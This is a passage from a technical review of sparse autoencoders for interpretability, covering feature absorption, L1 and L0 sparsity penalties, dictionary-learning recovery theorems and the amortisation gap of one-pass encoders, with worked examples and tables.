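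A commenter, Lawrence, objected that these inputs all lie on the two diagonals, so the diagonals are the data's real features, and the lead author agreed. But when the strengths varied independently, so that the inputs filled a square, the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more consistently. When Anders and colleagues made 75% of the inputs contain only one feature, the autoencoders found the original features more often, but not reliably.

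Comparing the average penalties of exact codes helps separate the causes. The table covers the case where strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the network stores all four features at equal length.

| Inputs | L1, original features | L1, diagonals | L0, original features | L0, diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y at equal strength | 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| x and y at independent strengths | 1 | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
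| One feature alone in 75% of inputs | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 2 |

With equal strengths, both penalties favour the diagonals. With independent strengths, L0 is the same for both dictionaries, so only L1 favours the diagonals. When most inputs contain a single feature, both penalties favour the original features, so the remaining failures probably occurred because training stopped at a worse solution. Till suspected a similar problem in the equal-strength runs, where few autoencoders learned the exact diagonals even though they have the lowest loss.

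### Feature absorption

Merging two features usually uses up a latent that could have represented something else, but not if one of the features never appears without the other. For example, the feature "starts with S" should be present whenever a language model reads the token "short". The latent for "short" can include the "starts with S" direction in its column, so the general "starts with S" latent can stay off for that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. It is a problem for interpretability because the general latent seems to detect a simple property but misses apparently arbitrary examples of it.

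In the first experiment, an L1 autoencoder with four latents was trained on four orthogonal features, each with strength 1. When the features were independent, it recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could appear only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's column became a mixture of both features.

Their proof that absorption lowers the loss lets the child's column grow longer than 1, but the result also holds for columns of length 1. Suppose the child's column includes the parent's direction with weight δ relative to its own. When both features are present, the exact code has an L1 norm of

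√(1 + δ²) + 1 − δ

The L1 penalty falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. L0 stays at 2 until δ reaches 1, where it drops to 1. Both penalties are lowest at full absorption, but L1 also decreases with every small step towards it, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

Partial absorption also lowers L1. In a version of the experiment with varying parent strength, the parent's latent stayed weakly active to correct the reconstruction. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent's 0.22. These sum to 1.49, compared with 2 for separate latents, but L0 is the same because two latents are active in both cases. The parent's latent switched off completely only when the parent was weaker, for example at 0.75.

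In language models, the researchers looked for latents that detect the first letter of a token, mainly using Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. One autoencoder with about 16,000 latents had a latent that responded to most tokens starting with S but not to "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. The cosine between this second latent's column and the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

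They then checked whether Gemma used this contribution to name the first letter. Switching off the "short" latent had a much larger effect than switching off any other, but had no significant effect after they removed the "starts with S" direction from its column. Absorption appeared in every autoencoder they tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones.

### Absorption without an L1 penalty

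Most of those autoencoders had no L1 penalty. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, an activation function that sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, and its training penalises L0. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in L1 and TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption can therefore occur in language models without an L1 penalty, although these results don't show whether the penalty makes it more common.

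They reproduced absorption in a toy BatchTopK autoencoder, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. The limit was 2, but the data had an average of 2.14 active features. Using one latent for both the parent and child when they occurred together would reduce the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. The absorption may therefore have been partly caused by the limit being slightly too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that too low a limit can make latents mix features even without a hierarchy.

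L0 can also favour replacing several children with their parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although here the specific features disappear instead of taking over from the general one. They model each child as a shared parent direction plus a separate part of size α, and compare two dictionaries. If k children are active, coding each child gives an L0 of k and no error. Using only the parent gives an L0 of 1 and a squared error of α²k. With the ½ in the loss, the parent alone is cheaper when

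c > α²k / (2(k − 1))

For three active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.19. L1 gives a much weaker incentive for this replacement than L0 does. Switching from coding the three children exactly to using the parent alone lowers L0 from 3 to 1, but lowers the L1 norm only from 3.35 to 3. Zhang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on such data with 16 combinations of settings. In 12 of them, the change from children to parent came within one active latent of the predicted point. In the other four, the dictionaries kept both the parent and the separate parts of the children.

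Training can get stuck in an absorbed solution even when the loss has no sparsity penalty. Tang, Saini and colleagues study autoencoders that minimise only reconstruction error and get their sparsity from the activation function (*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). They prove that hierarchical features can produce absorption at partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. Their analysis approximates each input as having only one active feature, so it doesn't directly cover a parent and child that are active together.

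Reconstruction error can also produce mixed latents when there are too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on a parent feature present in 25% of inputs and a child feature present in 20% of those. The latent's column included the child at about a quarter of the parent's weight, close to the ratio of 0.24 that minimises squared error without any penalty. Raising the L1 penalty didn't prevent this mixing, because the child never appeared without the parent and so never activated the latent on additional inputs.

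The result was different when the child could also appear without the parent. In that case, mixing some of the child into the latent made it activate on more inputs, and an L1 penalty a hundred times larger removed the mixture. In Gemma 2 2B, L1 autoencoders also seemed to mix features this way less than BatchTopK ones, and *Feature Hedging* tentatively attributes this difference to the same effect.

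*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared several designs on synthetic data with 16,384 known features, many of them in hierarchies. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best. They add reconstruction losses for smaller groups of latents, so the general latents have to reconstruct the input even without the specific ones. The version tested also used BatchTopK to limit L0, so its advantage over plain BatchTopK came from the extra losses. Its latents still detected features less accurately than simple classifiers trained on the correct labels, with an average F1 score of about 0.88 against 0.97. When the features' strengths varied widely, L1 autoencoders learned the most accurate feature directions.

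## What the guarantees say once the dictionary is learned

The recovery theorems for L1 assume that the dictionary D is known. When an autoencoder has to learn D too, recovery also depends on whether the right dictionary has the lowest loss and whether training can reach it.

### How the loss stops being convex

The loss ½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁ is convex in h for a fixed D, and convex in D for fixed codes, since finding the best D is then a least-squares problem. It is not convex in D and h together, because the reconstruction multiplies them. For example, if x = 1 and the dictionary and code are single numbers d and h, the error ½(1 − dh)² is zero at d = h = 1 and at d = h = −1, but ½ at their midpoint, d = h = 0.

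Requiring non-negative codes rules out that pair of solutions, but not the earlier pair in which two latents swap places. Let the features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let x = (1, 0). The loss is λ with the columns in either order. Averaging the two solutions makes both columns (½, ½) and the code (½, ½), which reconstructs x as (½, ½). The L1 norm is still 1, but the loss is now λ + ¼.

Geng, Wang and Wright (2011), in *On the Local Correctness of ℓ1-minimization for Dictionary Learning*, count 2ᴺN! equivalent solutions for N latents, because the latents can be reordered and each can have its sign flipped. Non-negative codes rule out the sign flips but still allow N! orderings, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶ for 512 latents.

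Classical dictionary learning uses the remaining convexity by alternating between two steps. It solves the L1 problem for every code with D fixed, then refits D with the codes fixed. Neither step can raise the loss, but the process can still stop at a poor dictionary that could be improved only by changing D and the codes together.

An autoencoder keeps only one of these two convex steps. With the encoder fixed, refitting D is still a least-squares problem. With D fixed, the loss is not convex in the encoder weights, because of the ReLU. Take one feature of strength 1, one latent with the correct column, and one encoder weight w. The activation is max(w, 0), so the loss is

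½(1 − max(w, 0))² + λ max(w, 0)

For λ = 0.1, the minimum loss is 0.095, at w = 0.9. For every negative w, the loss is ½ and the slope is zero, so a latent that starts there never moves. Researchers call such latents dead. A per-input solver has no such flat region. If it starts from h = 0, the slope is −0.9 and the activation rises immediately.

Tang and colleagues call this structure piecewise biconvex. They divide the encoder weights into regions according to which features activate which latents. Within a region, each ReLU is either off or linear, so the loss is convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder and convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder. Their theorem omits biases and the L1 penalty, but adding the penalty would not change the result, because the sum of the activations is linear in the encoder weights within a region.

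### Is the true dictionary a local minimum?

A dictionary is a local minimum if no small change to it lowers the loss, and a global minimum if no other dictionary has a lower loss. Theorists began with the weaker property, asking whether the true dictionary that generated the data is a local minimum. If it isn't, training will move away from it even when it starts there.

Most of these results leave out noise and λ. A dictionary's score is the smallest L1 norm of any coefficients that reproduce a data vector exactly, averaged over the data.

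Suppose two features are orthogonal and have non-negative strengths a and b, so that x = (a, b). If the second dictionary column is tilted slightly towards the first, to about (ε, 1), the exact code becomes (a − εb, b). When both features are active, the L1 norm falls by εb. When only the second is active, the first entry changes from 0 to −εb, and the L1 norm rises by εb. The true dictionary therefore has a lower total L1 norm than the tilted one if the second feature's total strength is greater on inputs where it appears alone than on inputs where it appears with the first. If a were negative as often as positive, the changes on shared inputs would cancel out, and the true dictionary would have the lower norm as long as the second feature sometimes appeared alone.

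Gribonval and Schnass published the first theorem of this kind in 2010. They assumed noiseless data, random codes with Gaussian strengths, and a square dictionary (one with as many columns as dimensions). They proved that if the columns are close enough to orthogonal and there are enough data, the true dictionary is very probably a local minimum. But a square dictionary of independent columns has no superposition, and every vector has exactly one code.

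Geng and colleagues extended the result to overcomplete dictionaries, which have more columns than dimensions. They assume each code has k active entries in random positions, with strengths drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero. They prove that the true dictionary and codes are very probably a local minimum if k is at most a constant divided by the coherence μ and at most a constant fraction of N. Apart from the constants, the coherence theorem requires the same sparsity when D is known.

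The theorem requires more than about N³k training vectors. For 4,096 columns and 20 active features that is 1.4 trillion, while Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion. This requirement is probably far larger than necessary. In simulations with only 5N ln N vectors, which would be about 170,000 for 4,096 columns, local minimisation recovered the dictionary almost exactly when the codes were sparse enough, with a fairly sharp boundary between success and failure. A more serious limitation for sparse autoencoders is that the proof relies on strengths that average zero, whereas a ReLU's non-negative activations have a positive average.

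Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, went back to square dictionaries and found a condition that is almost exact. If it holds, the true dictionary is a local minimum, and if the reverse inequality holds, it is not. When every pair of columns has the same inner product μ, the condition is

μ√k < (N − k)/(N − 1)

For large N, this allows k to grow like 1/μ² instead of 1/μ. An experiment checked the boundary by starting a standard algorithm at the true dictionary, with 10 columns and 2,000 vectors at a time, and measuring how far its estimate moved away. The results agreed well with the formula.

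Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, allowed non-negative codes, again for square dictionaries without noise. Applied to 1,000 columns in 1,000 dimensions, all with inner products of 0.1, the three conditions give very different limits:

| Condition | Activations | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| Gribonval and Schnass | Either sign | None |
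| Wu and Yu | Either sign | 84 |
| Wang and colleagues | Non-negative | 550 |

Gribonval and Schnass's condition fails here no matter how sparse the codes are, because it adds up the overlaps with all 999 other columns, including those of inactive features. For non-negative codes, some overlap between columns raises the guaranteed limit above the 500 that holds for orthogonal columns. Features that appear together pull their columns towards each other, as in the tilt example, and existing overlap between the columns partly offsets this pull.

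The result closest to a sparse autoencoder's loss is one that Wu and Yu credit to Gribonval and colleagues (2014). It covers overcomplete dictionaries, noisy data and the lasso objective, but it too is about local minima.

### A true dictionary that is not the global minimum

Wang and colleagues also give an example in which a wrong dictionary has a lower L1 norm than the true one. The true columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each feature is active 67% of the time, independently of the other. When both are active, their strengths are nearly equal in size, so the data points lie close to the two diagonals. The wrong dictionary's columns lie along these diagonals.

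The distribution they used gives these averages:

| Dictionary | Average L1 | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 10.75 | 1.34 |
| Diagonals | 10.59 | 1.78 |

When both features are active, the diagonal code has one large entry and one small one. This reduces L1 by more than the diagonals increase it when only one feature is active. L0 counts the small entry in full, so it is lower for the true dictionary. The error therefore comes from using L1, not from noise or a failure of training.

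With the example's distribution of strengths, the diagonals have the lower L1 norm only if each feature is active on more than about 65% of inputs. The features that researchers hope to find in language models are active far less often. However, rare features can cause the same problem if they usually appear together, as in the earlier examples of merging.

The true dictionary in this example is still a local minimum. Moving away from it raises the L1 norm in proportion to the distance, like |t| near zero, while moving away from the diagonals raises it more like t². Wang and colleagues call the first kind of minimum sharp. It is sharp because many activations under the true dictionary are exactly zero, and any tilt of the columns makes them non-zero, which raises the L1 norm in proportion to the tilt. Under the diagonals, every input with an active feature gives two non-zero activations and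 no zeros, so a tilt doesn't cause this proportional increase.

They prove that this holds in general for square dictionaries without noise. If the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum, it is the only one, apart from reorderings and sign changes. Otherwise, there is none. The proof requires feature strengths to vary continuously, because features of fixed strength can cancel exactly under a wrong dictionary and create zeros there too. The result therefore doesn't cover toy data in which every active feature has strength 1.

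The function |t| has a sharp minimum at zero, which stays in place when a small linear function is added, whereas adding the same linear function to t² moves its minimum. Wang and colleagues use this difference to test a learned dictionary one column at a time, without knowing the true dictionary.

### Why training may end somewhere else

A theorem about local minima applies near the true dictionary, but training starts far from it. Wang and colleagues calculate a distance within which the true dictionary is guaranteed to have the lowest L1 norm. For orthogonal columns, this distance is less than 0.09 in Frobenius norm. A random dictionary with 512 columns in 512 dimensions is about 30 away, even with its columns matched to the true ones as well as possible. The real region is probably larger than the proven one, but even the proven region may contain other local minima where training could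 stop.

A common remedy is to train from several random starting points and keep the dictionary with the lowest loss. In the example with the diagonals, that would select the wrong dictionary.

Some algorithms have been proven to reach the true dictionary. Wang and colleagues describe one by Spielman and colleagues, which solves a series of linear programmes and works for square dictionaries with up to about √N active features. For overcomplete dictionaries, Arora and colleagues either group the inputs into overlapping clusters and average within them, or use a dedicated procedure to find a starting point close to the true dictionary. These proofs don't apply to sparse autoencoders, because researchers train them by gradient descent from a generic starting point.

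### Autoencoder theory without the L1 penalty

Two recent theories analyse autoencoders directly, but both leave out the L1 penalty, and this turns out to affect their conclusions.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies autoencoders without biases, whose encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix. The features are non-negative and independent. The loss is the reconstruction error alone, as in TopK autoencoders. According to its main theorems, the true dictionary minimises this loss when the features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, but the autoencoder recovers the true codes only in the limit where almost every input has at most one active feature.

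One of their examples has three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0 because the two opposite features mostly cancel in the activation vector itself. An exact L1 solver would return the same code. The lower values resemble the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, but there is no penalty here.

They also claim that, in the sparse limit, the true dictionary is the only solution if there are as many latents as features, but this is not always true. Suppose the four features are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the latents point along the four diagonals. For x = (1, 0), the two nearest latents each have activation 0.71 and together reconstruct x exactly. The latents also reconstruct every other vector in the plane exactly, so the wrong dictionary has zero loss too. More generally, 2d latents that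 point both ways along d perpendicular axes can reconstruct any vector in d dimensions, whatever the features are.

An L1 penalty removes this ambiguity when features appear alone. The code for a lone feature of strength 1 has an L1 norm of 1 under the true dictionary and 1.41 under the diagonals. So although the problem is no longer convex, the L1 penalty still helps choose the dictionary as well as the codes.

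In one test, Cui and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on 200 synthetic features in 20 dimensions. As they had predicted, each latent responded to fewer features when the features were sparser. But the theorem for the sparse limit assumes that no two feature directions have a positive inner product, which is possible for at most 40 directions in 20 dimensions. With 200 features, the experiment breaks this assumption, so it supports the general trend but not the theorem.

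Tang and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs without recovering any true feature, and describe how training can get stuck. In their simplest example, two orthogonal features never appear together. One latent responds to both, and its column lies halfway between them, while the other latent is dead. The two features pull the column equally towards themselves, so the gradient is zero, although a better solution exists. They prove that if an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that some latent responds to more than one feature, such a point exists for that division.

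These points are partial minima, like those behind feature absorption, so changing the encoder and the decoder together may still lower the loss. Without the L1 penalty, the single live latent can turn to any direction between the two features with no change in the loss. With λ = 0.1, the total loss over the two inputs falls all the way from 0.631, when the latent is halfway between the features, to 0.595, when it represents only one of them, so gradient descent can follow this path. The other feature still has no latent, because the penalty cannot revive a dead one. Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents during training. When Tang and colleagues tried this on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the final loss.

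The error bound on their approximation of one active feature per input is informative only if the average number of active features is well below one, but their benchmark has about 10 active features out of 1,000, in 768 dimensions. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with some row of the encoder. TopK autoencoders with 16,000 latents recovered 84.9% of the features, and ReLU autoencoders recovered none.

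That result is weaker evidence against L1 than it looks. The ReLU autoencoders' average best cosine was only 0.205, and 16,000 random directions would score about 0.15, so the autoencoders had learned almost nothing about the features. This suggests a problem with the training or the penalty coefficient. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had already succeeded on similar data in 2022.

### The toy experiment that worked

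Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described that success in Conjecture's interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions. On average, five features were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained an autoencoder with 512 latents, a ReLU and an L1 penalty. To measure recovery, they found each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any learned column and averaged the results.

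Recovery was nearly complete for penalty coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. The loss averaged the squared error over the dimensions and the L1 norm over the latents, so this range is about λ = 0.0075 to 0.075 in the notation used here. When the penalty was too low, the autoencoder could still reconstruct the data well, but it learned the wrong directions, as expected from the example with perpendicular axes. With 512 latents, it has just enough to reconstruct any vector in 256 dimensions without learning the features.

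None of the theorems above covers this experiment. The codes were non-negative and the features were correlated, so the theorem for overcomplete dictionaries does not apply. The largest inner product between 512 random directions in 256 dimensions is about 0.28, so even with a known dictionary the coherence theorem would guarantee recovery of only two active features, not five. Training also began far from the true dictionary. Training still succeeded, so the theorems' conditions are not necessary, but the experiment does not show how widely this result holds.

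Autoencoders with up to eight times as many latents as features also recovered nearly all the features. The best penalty coefficient rose with the number of latents, at least partly because the loss averaged the L1 norm over the latents, a choice Sharkey later called a mistake. Doubling the number of latents halves λ for the same coefficient, so the coefficient has to double to keep the penalty the same.

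The results on a real model were unclear. The team trained the same kind of autoencoder on a language model with 31 million parameters, whose true features were unknown. They reasoned that dictionaries of different sizes should agree if they have found the true features, because there is only one correct set of features but many incorrect ones. On the synthetic data, this agreement was highest at the right size and penalty. On the language model, the average best cosine similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, with no clear peak.

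Conjecture listed several possible reasons, including dictionaries that were still too small, noise in the activations, and features that don't correspond to single fixed directions. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected too little training. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the language model lacked the structure of the synthetic data or the autoencoders failed to find it.

### A theory of near-optimal dictionaries

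The theorems about local minima concern whether small changes to the true dictionary improve it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead consider every dictionary whose reconstruction error is close to the lowest possible. They limit the number of active latents directly rather than using L1.

The guarantees apply when every vector is an exact sum of at most K out of M feature directions, with non-negative strengths, and the inputs include sufficiently varied examples of every combination of K features. The dictionary must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, which keeps it from mapping a sparse code to a vector that is much too short. The first theorem shows that no other dictionary of this kind can describe the inputs exactly with fewer than K active latents, and that any dictionary with fewer than M columns needs at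 least 2K active latents on some inputs. A dictionary that has M columns and needs at most K active latents is the true dictionary, up to reordering.

An autoencoder usually has too few latents for all the features and doesn't reconstruct its inputs exactly. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Suppose an autoencoder with m latents uses at most K of them per input, and its squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Then it recovers every feature that is sufficiently common compared with the combined frequency of all the features outside the m most common.

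The intuition behind the theorem is that merging features shortens descriptions less than it seems to. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could invent one word for the pair. But describing a tree on its own would then take the new word plus a second one that cancels the sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" do just as well and are more flexible. The theorem therefore assumes that, whenever one feature is active, any other given feature has at least a fixed chance of being inactive. Another theorem relaxes this assumption for families in which a parent feature is active whenever one of its two children is.

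The guarantee can be weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to √m, and √m is only 128 for an autoencoder with 16,384 latents. In simulations, the autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the features. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training reaches a near-optimal dictionary or whether an encoder can compute the required codes.

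Peng and colleagues tested the theory with TopK autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on the outputs of two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. If larger autoencoders add rarer features to the common ones, most features of a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the overlap was at most 15%.

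This is much better agreement than the Conjecture team found in 2022, but the models, the amount of data and the sparsity rule were all different, so we can infer little about L1 from the comparison. Agreement is also indirect evidence, because autoencoders with the same design could make the same mistakes, such as merging the same pairs of features.

The theory also predicts that a general feature that disappears in a medium-sized autoencoder, as in feature absorption, should return in a large enough one. A latent for words beginning with "a" followed this pattern. It covered nearly all such words in a small autoencoder, missed many in medium-sized ones and covered nearly all of them again at 131,072 latents. But the larger autoencoders could also have more latents active at once, up to 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit to 128 for the smaller ones, the pattern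 disappeared, so the cause was probably the low limit on active latents, not the total number of latents.

Peng and colleagues apply this reasoning to Anthropic's large autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, which used a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit. Those autoencoders contain clusters of latents with similar directions, such as one for places around San Francisco. The researchers think each of these latents mixes a shared general feature with a specific one because the penalty was too high. In their own autoencoders, the median cosine between the directions for different two-letter beginnings, such as "ap" and "ad", fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072 latents and twice as many active. They did not train any autoencoders with an L1 penalty, so it is untested whether a smaller λ would separate the San Francisco latents in the same way.

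## What is lost when one encoder pass replaces the L1 solver

A sparse autoencoder can compute poor codes even with a good dictionary. The recovery theorems assume a solver that runs on each activation vector until it reaches the L1 minimum, but an encoder makes a single pass through one matrix, a bias and a ReLU. Researchers call such an encoder amortised because it is trained once, after which each code takes little computation. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between its codes and the best obtainable ones.

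### One step of the solver

The simplest per-input solver is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. For non-negative codes, each step replaces h with

max(h + ηDᵀ(x − Dh) − ηλ, 0)

where η is a step size. The vector x − Dh is whatever the current code leaves unexplained, and its inner products with the columns show which latents would explain more of it. The step raises those latents, subtracts ηλ from every latent for the penalty, and sets negative results to zero. If η is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, the codes converge to an L1 minimum.

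FISTA, the solver that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used in the experiments above, is ISTA with momentum. Each step starts from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. After t steps, FISTA's loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant divided by t², compared with a constant divided by t for ISTA.

Starting from h = 0, the first ISTA step gives max(ηDᵀx − ηλ, 0), which is a ReLU encoder with weights ηDᵀ and bias −ηλ. A trained encoder can have other weights, but a single pass can't use the reconstruction error of its first estimate to correct that estimate. Gregor and LeCun's LISTA (2010) is a network whose layers imitate successive ISTA steps with learned weights. Vompa likens the one-pass encoder to LISTA without the refinement.

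An encoder pass takes about Nd multiplications. Each later ISTA step takes about twice as many, because it has to compute both Dh and the inner products with the columns of D. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give 100 to 300 steps as typical for FISTA and 10 to 20 for LISTA, so a full FISTA solve takes a few hundred times as much computation as one encoder pass.

### A feature that one pass misses

The three directions in a plane, 120° apart, show what the solver's extra steps achieve. If the first feature has strength 1 and the second has strength 3, then x = d₁ + 3d₂. The non-negative codes that produce x are (1 + t, 3 + t, t) with t ≥ 0. Their L1 norm is 4 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, so minimising L1 recovers (1, 3, 0).

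Now suppose the encoder has no bias and its rows match the dictionary columns. Each pair of directions has an inner product of −½, so the first latent receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the ReLU sets it to zero. The second receives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the third receives −2. The output is (0, 2.5, 0), which misses the weaker feature.

ISTA makes the same mistake in its first step and then corrects it. With λ = 0.1 and η = ⅔, the codes are:

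| Step | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 2.36 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 2.77 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 2.80 | 0 |

After the first step, the second latent accounts for about half of its feature. The rest is too small to keep the first latent off, so the first latent turns on. In the limit, each activation is 0.2 too low because of ordinary shrinkage.

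Different encoder weights can fix this case. If the first latent's row is (1, 0.58), its inner product is 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂, so it outputs the correct strength of 1. But its inner product with d₃ is −1. When the first feature appears with the third instead, at strengths 1 and 3, the latent receives 1 − 3 = −2, which is further from the correct strength of 1 than the −0.5 the matched encoder would give.

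No choice of weights and bias works for both pairs. Consider four activation vectors:

| Vector | Coordinates | Is the first feature present? |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ + 3d₂ | (−0.5, 2.60) | Yes |
| d₂ | (−0.5, 0.87) | No |
| d₃ | (−0.5, −0.87) | No |
| d₁ + 3d₃ | (−0.5, −2.60) | Yes |

All four points lie on one vertical line, with the first feature present only at the two ends. A latent's input before the ReLU changes at a constant rate along any line, so if it is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them. A latent that detects the feature in both pairs must therefore also turn on for d₂ and d₃, where the feature is absent. Minimising L1 over non-negative codes finds the correct features for all four points.

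### The amortisation gap theorem

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that when there are more features than dimensions, no encoder consisting of one linear map and a ReLU can recover every sparse code. Their theorem assumes that any code with up to k active features can occur, where k is at least 2, and that the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property, which makes recovery possible in principle.

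The proof for non-negative codes is short. Let P = WD, where W is the encoder matrix. Then Pᵢⱼ is the input to latent i's ReLU when feature j is present alone at strength 1.

1. When only feature i is present, latent i must output 1, so Pᵢᵢ = 1.
2. When features i and j are both present at strength 1, latent i receives Pᵢᵢ + Pᵢⱼ and must still output 1, so Pᵢⱼ = 0.
3. Repeating this for every pair makes P the N × N identity matrix, which has rank N. But P is the product of W and D, and D maps every code into d dimensions, so the rank of P is at most d. Since d is less than N, this is a contradiction.

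Adding a bias still leaves P with rank N. The first two steps still force Pᵢⱼ to be zero, and a latent that stays off when other features are present must have a bias of zero or less, so Pᵢᵢ must be at least 1.

The second step requires two features to be active at once. If only one is ever active, the matched encoder is perfect in the plane, because the inner products are 1, −½ and −½.

The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible code, so an encoder that got a single rare code wrong by 0.001 would have an amortisation gap in this sense. The theorem therefore doesn't show how large the gap is in practice. O'Neill and colleagues explain that the strict standard of exact recovery is why the theorem doesn't contradict earlier positive results by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019). Those results show that the encoder succeeds on most codes if the codes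 come from a random distribution and the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary.

*On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion for a ReLU encoder and independent, non-negative features. Its encoder uses the dictionary columns as weights, subtracts the average activation vector from x, and adds each latent's average activation back before the ReLU. This removes the average interference from other features and leaves only its fluctuations, which are small if the columns are nearly orthogonal and few features are active.

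The conclusion is reasonable, but the probability bound cannot be right as stated. For 2,048 random directions in 512 dimensions, it would make perfect recovery almost certain, but the overlaps between active features rule that out. The error measure is also lenient because it averages over all latents. If 20 of 2,048 features are active at strength 1, a code of all zeros has an average error of less than 0.01.

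### How many features one pass can separate

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove bounds on how many dimensions a linear decoder needs when small errors are allowed. To estimate every feature's strength to within ε, for every code with k of N features active at strength at most 1, the decoder needs at least a constant times (k²/ln k) ln(N/k) dimensions, and a constant times k² ln N is enough. L1 minimisation needs only a constant times k ln(N/k).

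The required dimension grows with k² because interference can add up. In the worst case, all k active features shift an inactive latent in the same direction, so each may contribute only about ε/k if the total is to stay within ε. Fitting N directions with all inner products below ε/k takes about k² ln N/ε² dimensions.

The lower bound is harder to prove because the direction that reads a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. In two dimensions, for example, the row (1, 0.58) reads the first feature without interference from the second, although d₁ and d₂ overlap. Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, some reading direction overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so activating the corresponding features together causes an error above ε.

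Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't lower the requirement. A latent turns on when its input passes a threshold, so an encoder that always identified the active features would give a linear test for each feature. The same lower bound applies to such tests, even if every feature is either present or absent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues set the constants to 1 and estimate that linear recovery of a million features, 100 of them active, needs about 20,000 dimensions, compared with the 920 mentioned earlier for nonlinear recovery.

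These figures are for the worst code, and one pass does much better when features are very sparse. Suppose k features are active at strength 1 and the coherence is μ. With a matched encoder, every active latent receives at least 1 − (k − 1)μ and every inactive one at most kμ. The first bound is larger than the second when k < ½(1 + 1/μ), which is the condition in the coherence theorem. So when features have equal strength, a single pass with a suitable threshold finds the support in every case the theorem covers.

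Typical codes are also easier than the worst ones. Vompa considers random directions and a set of active features fixed in advance, and proves that without noise a matched linear decoder is accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ)

Like the requirement for L1, this one grows with k rather than k², but its constant is larger. For the layer of 512 neurons with 2,048 random columns, ε = ½ and δ = 1%, the formula guarantees recovery of only four active features.

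With k features active at strength 1, the interference at an inactive latent has a standard deviation of about √(k/512). With an activation threshold of ½, there is about a 6% chance of at least one false activation at k = 8, and there are about 39 false activations at k = 30. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would leave about one false activation at k = 30, but it would also miss about six of the 30 real features. The lasso, by comparison, can identify which features are active in a typical code with up to about 31 active features in a layer of this size. Training can give an encoder better weights than the matched weights assumed here, particularly if some combinations of features never occur.

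### Similar columns and dead latents

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that L1 gives the encoder an especially difficult function to imitate. If two columns are very similar, a small change in x can cause a large change in the L1 code. For columns with an inner product of 0.99, moving one unit of activation from one latent to the other changes x by only 0.14, so the code changes ten times as much as x.

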